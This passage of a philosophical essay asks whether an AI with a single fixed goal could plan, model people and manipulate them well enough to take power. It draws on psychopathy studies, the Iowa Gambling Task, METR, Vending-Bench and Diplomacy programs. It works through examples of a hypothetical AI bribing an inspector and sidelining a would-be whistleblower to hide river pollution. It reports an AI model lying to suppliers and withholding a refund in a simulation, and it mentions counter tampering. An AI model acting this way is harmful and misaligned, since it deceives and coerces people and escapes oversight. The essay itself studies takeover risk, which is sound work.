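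Schmidtz takes the idea further by asking why organisms want to survive at all. He answers that an organism whose only instinct was to replicate would be bad at replicating, and would do better with other goals, such as eating, having sex and staying alive. He argues similarly that people who have nothing to live for may lose the will to live, so even someone who began with only a desire to survive would have a reason to find other things to care about.

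A purely instrumental agent could adopt new ends in the way Schmidtz describes, because his model uses ordinary means-end reasoning. An agent that asks whether adopting a new end would serve one it already has is judging means. If the paperclip agent found that a mine runs better under a manager that values mining for its own sake, it could build such a machine and put it in charge.

A paperclip agent would risk losing its goal if it changed itself in the same way. Schmidtz compares a person's original end to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. Kate has no reason to mind that she no longer has her teenage wish for a career. But a paperclip agent that came to love mining might one day leave the ore in the ground because it found the mine beautiful. To keep its goal, it would do better to treat most of its new enthusiasms as rules it could cancel.

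### Does intelligence need competing values?

In his August 2026 paper on the evolutionary origin of values, Heylighen argues that such rules can't replace real diversity. He stresses that an organism's values often conflict. When an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, the fear that hunger had overruled may take over and make it run. A person may eat without restraint when hungry and remember her diet when she isn't. Heylighen considers this inconsistency an advantage, because other concerns restrain those that favor extreme actions, and a neglected concern can take over when circumstances change.

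He expects an AI forced to maximize a single quantity to do worse for several reasons. It would miss good ideas by ignoring lines of thought that didn't directly serve its goal. It would be more likely to exploit loopholes in how its designers measured success. And he thinks pursuing only one goal, such as making paperclips, would confine it to a very small niche.

We can test this argument by asking whether an agent with a single goal could imitate the balance with a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose a robot's only goal is to pick as many berries as it can before it stops working. It expects to pick 1,000 more. A twig cracks, and the robot estimates a 2% chance that a bear is about to destroy it. If it leaves now, it will lose the last five berries on the bush.

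- Stay: 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 0 = 980
- Leave: 995

The robot leaves. When the woods are quiet and the chance of a bear is only 0.1%, staying is worth 999 berries, so it stays. To an observer, it would seem to have both hunger and fear. It can avoid repeating the calculation every time by adopting the rule of leaving whenever a twig cracks, and learning from experience when to make exceptions.

The same reasoning answers the worry about missed ideas. A planner that expects surprises has a reason to keep resources in reserve and explore things of no obvious use, because some of them may turn out to help. The worry about loopholes is more serious. If an agent's real goal is a high number on a counter, it may find a way to tamper with the counter and then care only about protecting it. This would make the agent useless to its designers, and perhaps less ambitious. But the risk applies only to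 some goals, since an agent that wants actual paperclips gains nothing from a false count.

Heylighen's best reply would be that nobody knows how to set the balance. He points out that even someone buying an ordinary product weighs more considerations than she could list, and couldn't say how much each one counts. Evolution took billions of years to tune the values of living things, and a designer couldn't write them all down. But a machine can learn a balance without anyone writing it down, as Heylighen says language models do when they absorb human values from text. It is harder to say whether a machine could do so without learning it from humans. In people, at least, certain brain injuries that disturb emotion also seem to impair planning, so calculation may not easily replace the balance.

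The berry robot would also be cautious only as long as caution brought it more berries, while an animal's fear can persist when it no longer does any good. Independent values sometimes do badly by the standard that produced them. The desire for sex, for example, evolved because it led to children, yet people act on it while using contraception. That may be good for them, but it doesn't suggest that a collection of independent values serves a given goal better than a well-designed policy does.

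Heylighen also argues that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets and the weather, because nobody can get enough information to predict them far ahead. If he is right, long-range plans for world domination are less promising than they sound. But the limit applies equally to planners that can judge their ends, and it would also hold back humans in a conflict.

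### AI agents on long tasks

The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

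Progress has since been faster. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was almost five hours, with an uncertainty range of just under two hours to more than twenty. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents had reached the multi-day research tasks that Jungco described.

METR also examined why agents failed. In more than a third of the failures it looked at from an early version of GPT-4, the agent had repeated an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 rarely did this, but half of its failures came from abandoning the task too soon. These are errors in judging means. An agent that keeps trying a broken command needs to notice that the command doesn't work, which it can do without judging whether the task is worthwhile.

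Small improvements in reliability can make long plans much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better still. METR attributed much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

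METR's tasks have clear goals, however, so they provide little evidence about vague ones. They also don't require an agent to keep a project going for months. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, comes closer to this by simulating a vending machine business run by an AI agent. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect its earnings. Each job is easy, but a full run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes.

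Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original experiment, ending with an average of about $2,200, but its results varied widely. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, in which agents forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't. Some then became fixated on an imaginary crisis and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided the business had closed, noticed it was still paying the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the point at which a model's working memory filled up, so forgetfulness alone doesn't explain them.

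The agent abandoned the business because of a false belief about a delivery, not because it had concluded that selling snacks was pointless. A person in its place would probably have stepped back and asked what was going on, which is the ability that Müller and Cannon emphasize. But she would have needed to ask whether the goods had really failed to arrive, and she could have done so while caring only about profit.

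Later models have done much better. In a year-long version of the simulation, Andon Labs told agents to do whatever it took to maximize their final bank balance. It reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average. The model also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. It outperformed earlier models while pursuing its goal with fewer scruples, which counts against the idea that poor judgment of ends had held them back.

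Claude was trained on human writing, which limits what this shows about other machines. Running a shop is also an unusually easy test of planning, because sales figures arrive every day and soon reveal mistakes. A plan to gain lasting power over people might produce no such feedback for years.

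## What do human cases of impaired moral or emotional judgment show?

Language models learned from people who can judge ends, so their success is little evidence of how well an agent could plan without that capacity. People with impaired moral or emotional judgment are another source of evidence. Some care very little about anyone else, while others keep normal intelligence after a brain injury but make ruinous decisions. If losing one kind of judgment regularly damages the others, a machine that can't judge ends might also plan poorly.

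### Railton's hypothesis

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a "root connection." If they do, engineers couldn't add ethical sensitivity to a finished intelligence as a separate part, or remove it without seriously damaging the system's ability to solve problems.

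His argument starts with how infants learn, and goes roughly like this:

1. An infant needs to predict her surroundings, and the people who look after her are the most important part of them.
2. To predict people well, she has to represent their goals and beliefs as theirs, and not as copies of her own.
3. She also has to trust people before she knows whether they deserve it. If she waited for proof, she would never have the experiences that could teach her whom to trust.
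4. The same abilities let her see that an action hurts someone, whether the person meant it, and who is reliable.
- Conclusion: Ethical sensitivity grows out of general learning and isn't a separate faculty.

Railton points out that children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. He also cites brain imaging that suggests ethical judgment relies heavily on a network people also use to remember, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking. He thinks human intelligence owes much to cooperation. A two-year-old child is about as good as a chimpanzee of the same age at solving problems alone, but the child can join a stranger in a shared task and then split the reward.

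He gives two further reasons, both about adults. He says psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, which makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans. He also says cold, calculating "Machiavellian" people may do well by exploiting a community that shares knowledge, but building and sustaining such a community takes more than cold calculation.

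Railton calls the evidence from psychopathy suggestive, and doesn't say that an amoral superintelligence is impossible. He also warns that a highly capable AI that couldn't question its goals would be more dangerous than one that could, which suggests he doesn't rule out that someone could build one.

Ethical sensitivity is also different from judging ends. An AI whose fixed final goal was human welfare might notice and respond to every harm without being able to ask whether welfare matters. So if Railton is right, an AI that doesn't care about people, such as the paperclip agent, would struggle, and this might be true whether or not it could question its goal.

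### Do callous people understand others less well?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes impulsiveness, low empathy and a tendency to manipulate people. The checklist clinicians use to diagnose it has two halves. The first covers how a person treats and feels about others, including lying and callousness. The second covers how the person lives, including irresponsibility and crime, and has little to do with failing to care about other people.

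Railton's hypothesis suggests that people who don't care about others should be worse at understanding them. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants. The studies tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel, which is a large part of modeling others' values. The correlation between psychopathic traits and performance was −0.126, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.168 to −0.083. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people will do worse about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

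The deficit is therefore probably real but very small. The correlation was slightly stronger for traits concerned with other people (−0.130) than for lifestyle traits (−0.112), as Railton might expect. But in samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, where the most severe cases should be, the correlation was −0.107 and the confidence interval included zero.

Studies disagree about whether people with psychopathic traits are worse at understanding others' thoughts and feelings. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, every boy with psychopathic tendencies got the maximum score of 14 on one theory of mind test, while autistic boys averaged 13.2. Ordinary boys averaged 13.93, so the test was too easy to reveal a subtle weakness. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*, reports that adults who described themselves as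 more callous were better at judging people's thoughts and intentions. By contrast, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in recognizing others' feelings and slightly larger deficits in sharing them.

A callous person might do badly on such tests because he can't take someone else's perspective or because he seldom bothers to. In 2018, the psychologists Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers tried to separate these possibilities by testing prisoners. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* describes the effect they relied on. A participant sees a figure in a room with, say, two dots on the wall in front of the figure and one on the wall behind it. When the experimenter asks how many dots the figure can see, people are slow to answer "two," because they can see three themselves. Most people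 are also slow to answer "three" when asked how many dots they themselves see, as if they couldn't help noticing what the figure sees.

When psychopathic prisoners answered questions about someone else's view, their own view interfered as much as it did for other prisoners. But when they answered questions about their own view, the other person's view didn't interfere. Prisoners who showed less of this second kind of interference tended to have more assault charges. *Thinking about Others' Minds* interprets the result as showing that psychopathic people can take another person's perspective when it helps them reach a goal, and ignore it when it doesn't. A purely instrumental agent might behave similarly.

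This experiment provides limited evidence. Song and colleagues count only 22 psychopathic prisoners and 28 others in another part of it, which tested whether people notice a social blunder. They calculate that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as the average one.

There is also some doubt about what the dot task measures. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018) found the same interference in conditions that involved no other person, so it may come from something simpler than reading minds. Santos worked on both studies. However, *Does interference between self and other perspectives in theory of mind tasks* looked for evidence that the effect merely reflects a general ability to suppress distracting responses, and found none.

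If the usual interpretation is right, psychopathic people can still model others but don't do so unless they have a reason to. That could still be a handicap. A manager who considers his staff's feelings only when he wants something from them may not notice that they are planning to leave. But a machine could avoid this mistake without caring about the people around it, by routinely checking what they want, because it has an instrumental reason to know.

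### Do they plan badly?

Railton's claim about impulse control and foresight is about judging the means to an end. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants from 12 countries and found small deficits in planning and in inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulse. The planning deficit is probably even smaller than the combined estimate, because studies that found no deficit seem to be missing from the literature.

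The deficits were associated with lifestyle traits, such as poor self-control. Traits such as boldness were associated with no deficit, and sometimes with better performance. This makes Railton's interpretation less convincing, because it suggests that psychopaths plan badly when they are impulsive, and that a calm person who cares little about others may plan well. But boldness isn't callousness, and meanness also tended to be associated with deficits in the studies that measured it separately. So the research doesn't cleanly separate the effects of not caring from those of poor self-control.

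Life outcomes are even harder to interpret. Song and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4.5% of adults are psychopathic, compared with 10% to 35% of offenders. This would make psychopathy between two and 35 times as common among offenders, which doesn't suggest that psychopathic people plan well over the long term. However, the checklist counts crime as a symptom, so part of the difference follows from the definition. Prisons also hold a disproportionate number of people whose plans failed, so most of these studies would probably miss a callous person who planned well enough to stay out of trouble.

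Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, retells a psychologist's account of one such person, his friend Dan. Dan had a successful media career and was known as lively company, but he lied constantly and felt no remorse. While still at school, he had realized at his best friend's funeral that he felt nothing, and that he wouldn't miss his parents either. One anecdote can't show how common such people are, but it suggests that someone can combine ordinary competence with almost no concern for others.

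Dan may still have been able to judge his ends, for example by asking himself whether fame was worth having and leaving broadcasting if he decided it wasn't. He lacked concern for other people, which is a possible final goal rather than the capacity to evaluate one. Psychopathy is therefore better evidence about whether intelligence requires caring about others than about whether it requires being able to question one's goals. Philosophers also debate whether psychopaths show that a person can know what is right without being moved by it, but settling that debate wouldn't tell us how well such a person can plan.

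### The gambling task

Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, produce a different pattern. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes patients who keep average intelligence and memory but can't make sensible decisions in daily life, and who seem to sacrifice their long-term interests. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to study this problem. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, each from any of four decks. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the payoffs:

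| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Someone who draws only from A and B will lose $2,500, more than she started with. Someone who draws only from C and D will gain $2,500. Healthy players gradually move to C and D, while the patients keep preferring A and B.

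Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily signals tied to emotion help people choose. When a healthy player reaches for a bad deck, her skin sweats slightly. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients' skin responded to wins and losses, but didn't develop this response before a bad choice. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began making good choices before they knew which strategy was better, as though bodily signals had guided them.

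Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged this last claim in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They repeated the experiment but asked players detailed, structured questions instead of open ones. According to Stocco and Fum (2007), these players knew more, and knew it earlier, than Bechara and colleagues had thought, and those who knew more played better. So healthy players may choose the good decks simply because they have noticed which decks are good.

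In reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that Maia and McClelland had tested only healthy people and hadn't measured their skin responses. This objection is fair, because Maia and McClelland's results cast doubt on one explanation of how healthy people choose but don't explain why the patients choose badly. Maia and McClelland's players also reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so emotion may still help people act on what they know. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further than Maia and McClelland and rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on feedback from the body.

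Whichever explanation is right, the patients seem to have trouble judging means. The experimenters give them the goal of winning money, so they don't have to decide whether money is worth having. They either fail to rank the decks by how well they serve this goal or fail to act on the ranking. A purely instrumental agent can, by definition, rank the decks and act on the ranking, so the patients are a poor model of one.

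The patients' trouble might also be with judging evidence. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first loss, so someone who is slow to give up a first impression will keep returning to it. Stocco and Fum mention that Fellows and Farah questioned what exactly the patients' impairment is.

Alternatively, the injury may change what the patients want. If a player cares only about the next card, $100 usually looks better than $50, and she isn't making a mistake when she draws from deck B. The patients would then be as skilled as before but care less about their future. That would be a change in their final goals, so it wouldn't show that a planner with stable goals needs emotions.

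A very simple program can do well at the task. Suppose it draws ten cards from each deck and calculates the averages. The two bad decks cost it $500 and the two good ones win it $500, so after 40 cards it still has $2,000. It now knows that A and B lose $25 a card on average, and that C and D gain $25. It draws the other 60 cards from C:

$2,000 + 60 × $25 = $3,500

The program does the task without bodily warning signals or feelings about money, so the task itself does not require emotion, even if human brains need emotion to do it. We can learn much less from the program about the patients' daily lives, where they are not given a fixed set of options. When someone chooses between two jobs, her feelings may sum up hundreds of things she has learned about bosses, commutes and boredom. A machine would need some other way to sum up what it has learned, but that would still be a way of judging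 means.

### Exploiting trust and building it

Railton's argument about Machiavellian people depends partly on trust games. In a typical version, an investor has $10 and can send it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. If they play only once, a selfish trustee will keep all $30. An investor who expects this will send nothing, so the two end up with $10 between them instead of $30.

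Economists have traditionally called this selfish play rational. Railton reports that people who score high on Machiavellianism are more likely to adopt it, though he gives no figures. He also says that it isn't the usual way to play in any known human community, and that the communities that work together most effectively depart from it the most. This is a good reason to think that a society made up entirely of selfish players would learn and achieve less than ours, but not that the Machiavellians have failed to understand the game.

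Nor does it follow that a selfish agent can't be trustworthy. Suppose the players may meet again, and the investor will keep sending $10 as long as the trustee returns half of the $30. A trustee who keeps everything gets $30 once and nothing afterward. One who always returns half gets $15 a round, and if the chance of another round is always p, her expected total is:

15 ÷ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this comes to $30, so she does equally well either way. At p = 0.9 it comes to $150. A trustee who cares only about money therefore has a reason to be fair whenever another round is more likely than not, and a purely instrumental agent could do the same calculation. It would cheat when it expected the relationship to end, and other agents who foresaw this would be wary of it. But people still do business with companies they have similar suspicions about. Railton himself compares future AI systems to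 companies and governments, and thinks these systems could make and keep agreements without having human emotions.

He also asks us to imagine self-driving cars that pool what they learn about the road, and others that each keep their data to themselves to gain an advantage. He is surely right that the cars that share will learn faster, but cars that all had the same final goal would share their data without any ethical concern for one another. Copies of one AI might do so too, if each wanted there to be more paperclips and didn't mind which copy made them. They could form a community of inquirers without needing to build trust as human strangers do.

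An AI that wanted to overpower humanity might not need to build such a community at first. Human scientists have already published most of what they know, and Railton grants that Machiavellians can achieve considerable long-term success at ordinary people's expense. His distinction matters more later, if the AI has destroyed the community it exploited and has to make its own discoveries.

### From brains to machines

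Railton's own evidence suggests that one brain network helps with memory, foresight and ethical judgment. An injury or a fault in its development could therefore harm all three, even if none of them depends on the others, just as one blown fuse can turn off both a refrigerator and a hall light. If this explains the human cases, we have no reason to expect the same combination of deficits in a machine with a different design.

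Railton could reply that brains may use the same network for these tasks because the tasks are alike, in which case a machine that learned them might also handle them together. This is plausible for noticing ethical considerations, because a machine that predicts people well must be able to tell when they are suffering, whatever its goals.

It is less plausible for acting on what it notices. Railton says that an artificial system could respond to other people's concerns if it modeled their inner states and gave their goals weight for their own sake. These are separate steps. Suppose a machine ranks its plans like this:

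value of a plan = paperclips + w × how well people fare

Here w is the weight the machine gives to people. If an engineer sets w to 0, the machine will choose different plans but can forecast how people will fare as accurately as before.

The best reply for Railton is that if w had been 0 from the beginning, the machine might never have paid people enough attention to learn to predict them well. Infants pay attention to people partly because they need them and want to be with them. But developers can train a machine by penalizing its wrong predictions, and it will then learn about people whether or not it cares about them.

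Denham doubts that people like Dan understand others as the rest of us do, and draws an analogy with looking at a still life. Most people simply see a bowl of fruit. Someone with a certain kind of brain injury might see only lines and colors, and have to look them up in an extremely long book of rules to work out that they show fruit. Denham argues that moral understanding is more like seeing the fruit, and that it depends on responding to other people with feeling. On this view, a psychopath may know the rules of morality without understanding what they are about.

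Even if Denham is right, an AI trying to gain power needs accurate predictions more than it needs this kind of understanding. A person would find the rule book far too slow, but a machine might get through it in an instant. Two studies described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* hint that people can also reach the same answers in different ways. In both, people with psychopathic traits judged others' feelings as well as anyone else, but with unusual brain activity. In one study, though, the unusual activity may have come from their first reaction to the pictures and not from the judgment.

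Several observations could help show whether the abilities merely share wiring in humans or whether one really needs the other:

| Test | If they only share wiring | If planning needs ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Study callous people with good self-control | They plan normally | They plan badly |
| Train two similar machines, only one of which gives weight to people | Both do equally well | The indifferent one stays behind, even with more training |
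| Repeat this with very different designs | Any deficits vary with the design | The same deficits keep appearing |
| Remove ethical sensitivity from a trained machine, then retrain its planning | Planning recovers alone | Planning recovers only if the sensitivity does |

A single clear case of excellent planning without ethical sensitivity would refute the claim that planning always requires it, but no number of people who lack both could prove the claim. Dan comes close to being such a case, but his career in broadcasting shows only ordinary human ability. Overpowering humanity would take far more, and planning might depend on ethical sensitivity only at that higher level.

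None of these tests quite measures purely instrumental competence, because ethical sensitivity isn't the same as the ability to judge ends. To measure that competence, researchers would need to train machines on something other than human writing, give them all the same final goal but only some the ability to revise it, and compare them on long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

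## Does understanding and manipulating people require sharing their values?

People who care little about others can still read them fairly well, but they have human brains, and most of them can probably question their own goals. A machine that had never cared about anything but paperclips would have to understand minds much less like its own. If it failed, people would keep surprising it, and it would have trouble winning them over or controlling them.

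### Two accounts of how minds understand minds

There are two main accounts of how people understand one another. On the simulation account, you use your own mind as a model. To guess whether a friend will mind that you forgot her birthday, you imagine someone forgetting yours, notice that you would be hurt, and expect the same of her. On the theory account, you infer hidden causes from behavior. You have learned that people who feel neglected tend to go quiet, and your friend has gone quiet, so she probably feels neglected. People may well do both.

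The simulation account seems to favor agents like us. If the paperclip agent imagined someone forgetting its birthday, it would learn nothing about how your friend would feel if you forgot theirs. It might be even worse at predicting a man who resigns from a good job on principle, because nothing in its own mind corresponds to deciding that a goal isn't worth having.

Simulating someone doesn't require sharing their preferences. A generous novelist can work out what a miser would do by pretending to want what misers want. Railton thinks an AI could simulate other people's feelings without "reliving the experience" if it became skilled enough at modeling their inner states from their behavior. Infants also learn not to assume that other people are just like them, and by nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do by watching.

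Simulation can also mislead. An honest person may be slow to suspect a swindler because she would never swindle anyone herself. The less two minds have in common, the more often such mistakes will happen, so the paperclip agent would have a stronger reason than we do to rely on inference.

### People who question their ends

Müller and Cannon don't develop their suspicion that an instrumental superintelligence would need to understand ethical reflection, but it could be turned into an argument like this:

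1. To keep lasting control over people, an agent has to predict what they will do when they question their ends. A soldier may defect, an engineer may convert to a religion that forbids her work, and a prisoner may die rather than betray his friends.
2. Only an agent that can judge its own ends can predict such things.
- Conclusion: An agent that can't judge its own ends can't keep lasting control over people.

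Step 1 is plausible, since one trusted engineer with second thoughts could ruin a takeover. Step 2 is more doubtful. People can predict processes they can't undergo themselves, as when a doctor who is immune to measles predicts its course. A defender of step 2 could reply that moral reflection is different because it consists of weighing reasons, and nobody can tell which reason will be most persuasive without feeling its force. One way to assess this reply is to consider how far an agent could get by inference alone.

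### Working out a motive from an action

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For motives, it looks like this:

P(motive given action) = P(action given motive) × P(motive) ÷ P(action)

Suppose the paperclip agent needs a permit for its factory. It offers the inspector a bribe, and she refuses. The agent thinks that either she is principled, or she would like the money but is afraid of getting caught. From what it knows about inspectors, it starts with a 20% probability that she is principled and 80% that she is only cautious. It estimates that a principled inspector would refuse this offer 95% of the time and a cautious one 30% of the time.

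- Principled and refuses: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19
- Cautious and refuses: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Probability that she is principled, given that she refused: 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.24) = 44%

The refusal has more than doubled the probability that she is principled, but caution is still the more likely explanation. So the agent makes a second offer that nobody could trace. It estimates that a principled inspector would again refuse 95% of the time, but a cautious one only 5%. If she refuses again, the probability that she is principled rises to 94%. The agent should now stop offering her money and try to convince her that the factory would be good for the town.

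The agent needs to allow that some people act on principle and to know roughly how they behave, but it doesn't need to admire principles or have any itself. If it had started by assigning zero probability to the inspector being principled, Bayes' rule would have kept that probability at zero however many bribes she refused, and the agent would have gone on looking for her price. A cynical schemer could fail in this way, but that would be a mistake about what people are like, and an agent can avoid it by keeping an open mind about their motives.

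### Predicting a change of mind

The same method can predict that someone will change his mind. Suppose the factory's accountant helps the agent hide how much waste goes into the river. He is loyal now, but his children swim there, and he hasn't yet put the two facts together. The agent estimates a 40% chance that he will start to think about it this year, and a 70% chance that he will then decide his job isn't worth it and report the factory:

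0.4 × 0.7 = 28%

One day, he asks to see the water tests. The agent thinks an accountant who is going to report the factory would ask this 50% of the time, and one who isn't would ask 10% of the time.

- Will report it and asks: 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14
- Won't report it and asks: 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072
- Probability that he will report it, given that he asked: 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.072) = 66%

By judging evidence, the agent has predicted that a man will reconsider what he is working for. It can now move him to another office or clean up the river.

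Plenty of people have turned against their employers, so the agent can base these estimates on their cases. It would have much less evidence about the first person to object to something that everyone else accepts. It might then have to follow her reasoning and work out where it leads for someone with her values, which is close to what the defender of step 2 says it can't do.

But following her reasoning is different from judging one's own ends. The agent could work out which conclusion best fits what she already cares about without treating any of it as a reason to change its own goal. A historian can work out why a medieval monk gave up his wealth without feeling any urge to give up hers. Müller and Cannon could ask why an agent that can reason this way wouldn't apply the same reasoning to its own goal of making paperclips. Perhaps it would, if its design let the result change its goal.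 But its predictions about people don't depend on whether it does.

An agent doesn't need to predict everyone perfectly. A friend's conversion or a colleague's resignation often surprises people, even though they can judge which goals are worth pursuing. An AI that was sometimes wrong about people could allow for its mistakes by keeping reserves and not depending on any one person.

### Tests of reasoning about other minds

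The best-known test of whether someone can reason about other minds is the false-belief task. In a typical version, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box. The person taking the test has to say where the girl will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she doesn't know about the move.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written tasks of this kind and reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5, an earlier model, fail. In one story, a character who can't see inside a bag of popcorn believes its label, which says "chocolate." When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would think it held chocolate.

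Ullman's result suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually go without keeping track of what the characters could see. Both models are very old, so the result is little evidence about current ones. Even with newer models, the tests would be limited evidence about manipulation, because the girl isn't trying to outwit anyone and never wonders whether she wants the marble. An agent trying to gain power would face people who were also trying to predict what it would do.

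### Programs that play Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to this. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They need each other's help to make progress, but only one can win, so they form alliances and break them. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

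*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned no-press Diplomacy by playing only against itself. In a two-player version, it decisively beat top human players. In the full seven-player game, it had much more trouble with opponents that played like humans. The table gives average scores. Seven equally good players would each score about 14.3%.

| Program | What it learned from people | Opponents | Score |
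|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Nothing | Six copies of a program based on human games | 11.0% |
| Version of DORA that started from human play | Moves | The same six | 36.3% |
| DORA, retrained | Nothing | Six people | 13% |
| Diplodocus-High | Moves | Six people | 27% |
| Cicero | Moves and messages | People, with conversation | 25.8% |

Learning by self-play resembles an extreme form of simulation, because the program prepares for opponents that choose moves the same way it does. This works in a two-player contest, where a good enough strategy holds up against anyone. It fails when success depends on cooperation, because there are many workable conventions about who attacks and who supports, and other players may use different ones. The researchers also trained a second DORA separately and tested each program alone among six copies of the other, where they scored only 7.5% and 3.2%. Both programs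 had the goal of winning and had learned in the same way, so the low scores can't be explained by a difference in values, but by a lack of information about each other's habits.

To supply such information about humans, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model to imitate human moves. Their program, Diplodocus, then assumed that each player tries to maximize something like this:

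expected score − λ × distance from human play

λ (lambda) sets how closely a player sticks to human habits. A player with a large λ plays much as people do, while one with a λ near zero does whatever is likely to win. When Diplodocus predicted the other players' moves, it allowed for values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it modeled them as following human habits to varying degrees. When it chose its own moves, it used 0.0001 on every turn after the first, which gave those habits very little weight.

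In 200 games with 62 people, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%. The margins of error are too large to show that they were better than the best humans, but they clearly did better than DORA. Three expert players later reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

Cicero also had to converse with other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained it on nearly 13 million messages from more than 40,000 human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Cicero used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, made a plan, and wrote messages to fit it. It estimated what someone who had sent a given message would usually do, and whether the sender would gain by doing something else, without trying to label the message as true or false.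 In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%.

Cicero was less good at handling people than these scores suggest, and its strength was mostly in tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which the human players knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Humans made a move they hadn't been planning 10.9% of the time when Cicero suggested it, and 21.1% of the time when another human suggested it. In games between copies of Cicero, being able to send messages made little difference to how well a copy did.

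The Diplomacy research is good evidence that a program can learn to work with people without learning to play like them. It also shows that some human data can be essential. However, the data came from people who have values and can judge which goals are worth pursuing, and the research doesn't show whether a machine could have learned as much without data from such people. Diplomacy is also a limited test because the rules give every player the same kind of goal, and although players often betray allies, few decide during a game that the goal itself is wrong.

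### Can AI change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in Britain on how well AI can influence people's opinions. The researchers had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

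Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tactics that depend on understanding the listener did surprisingly badly. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the listener, such as age, politics and the reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

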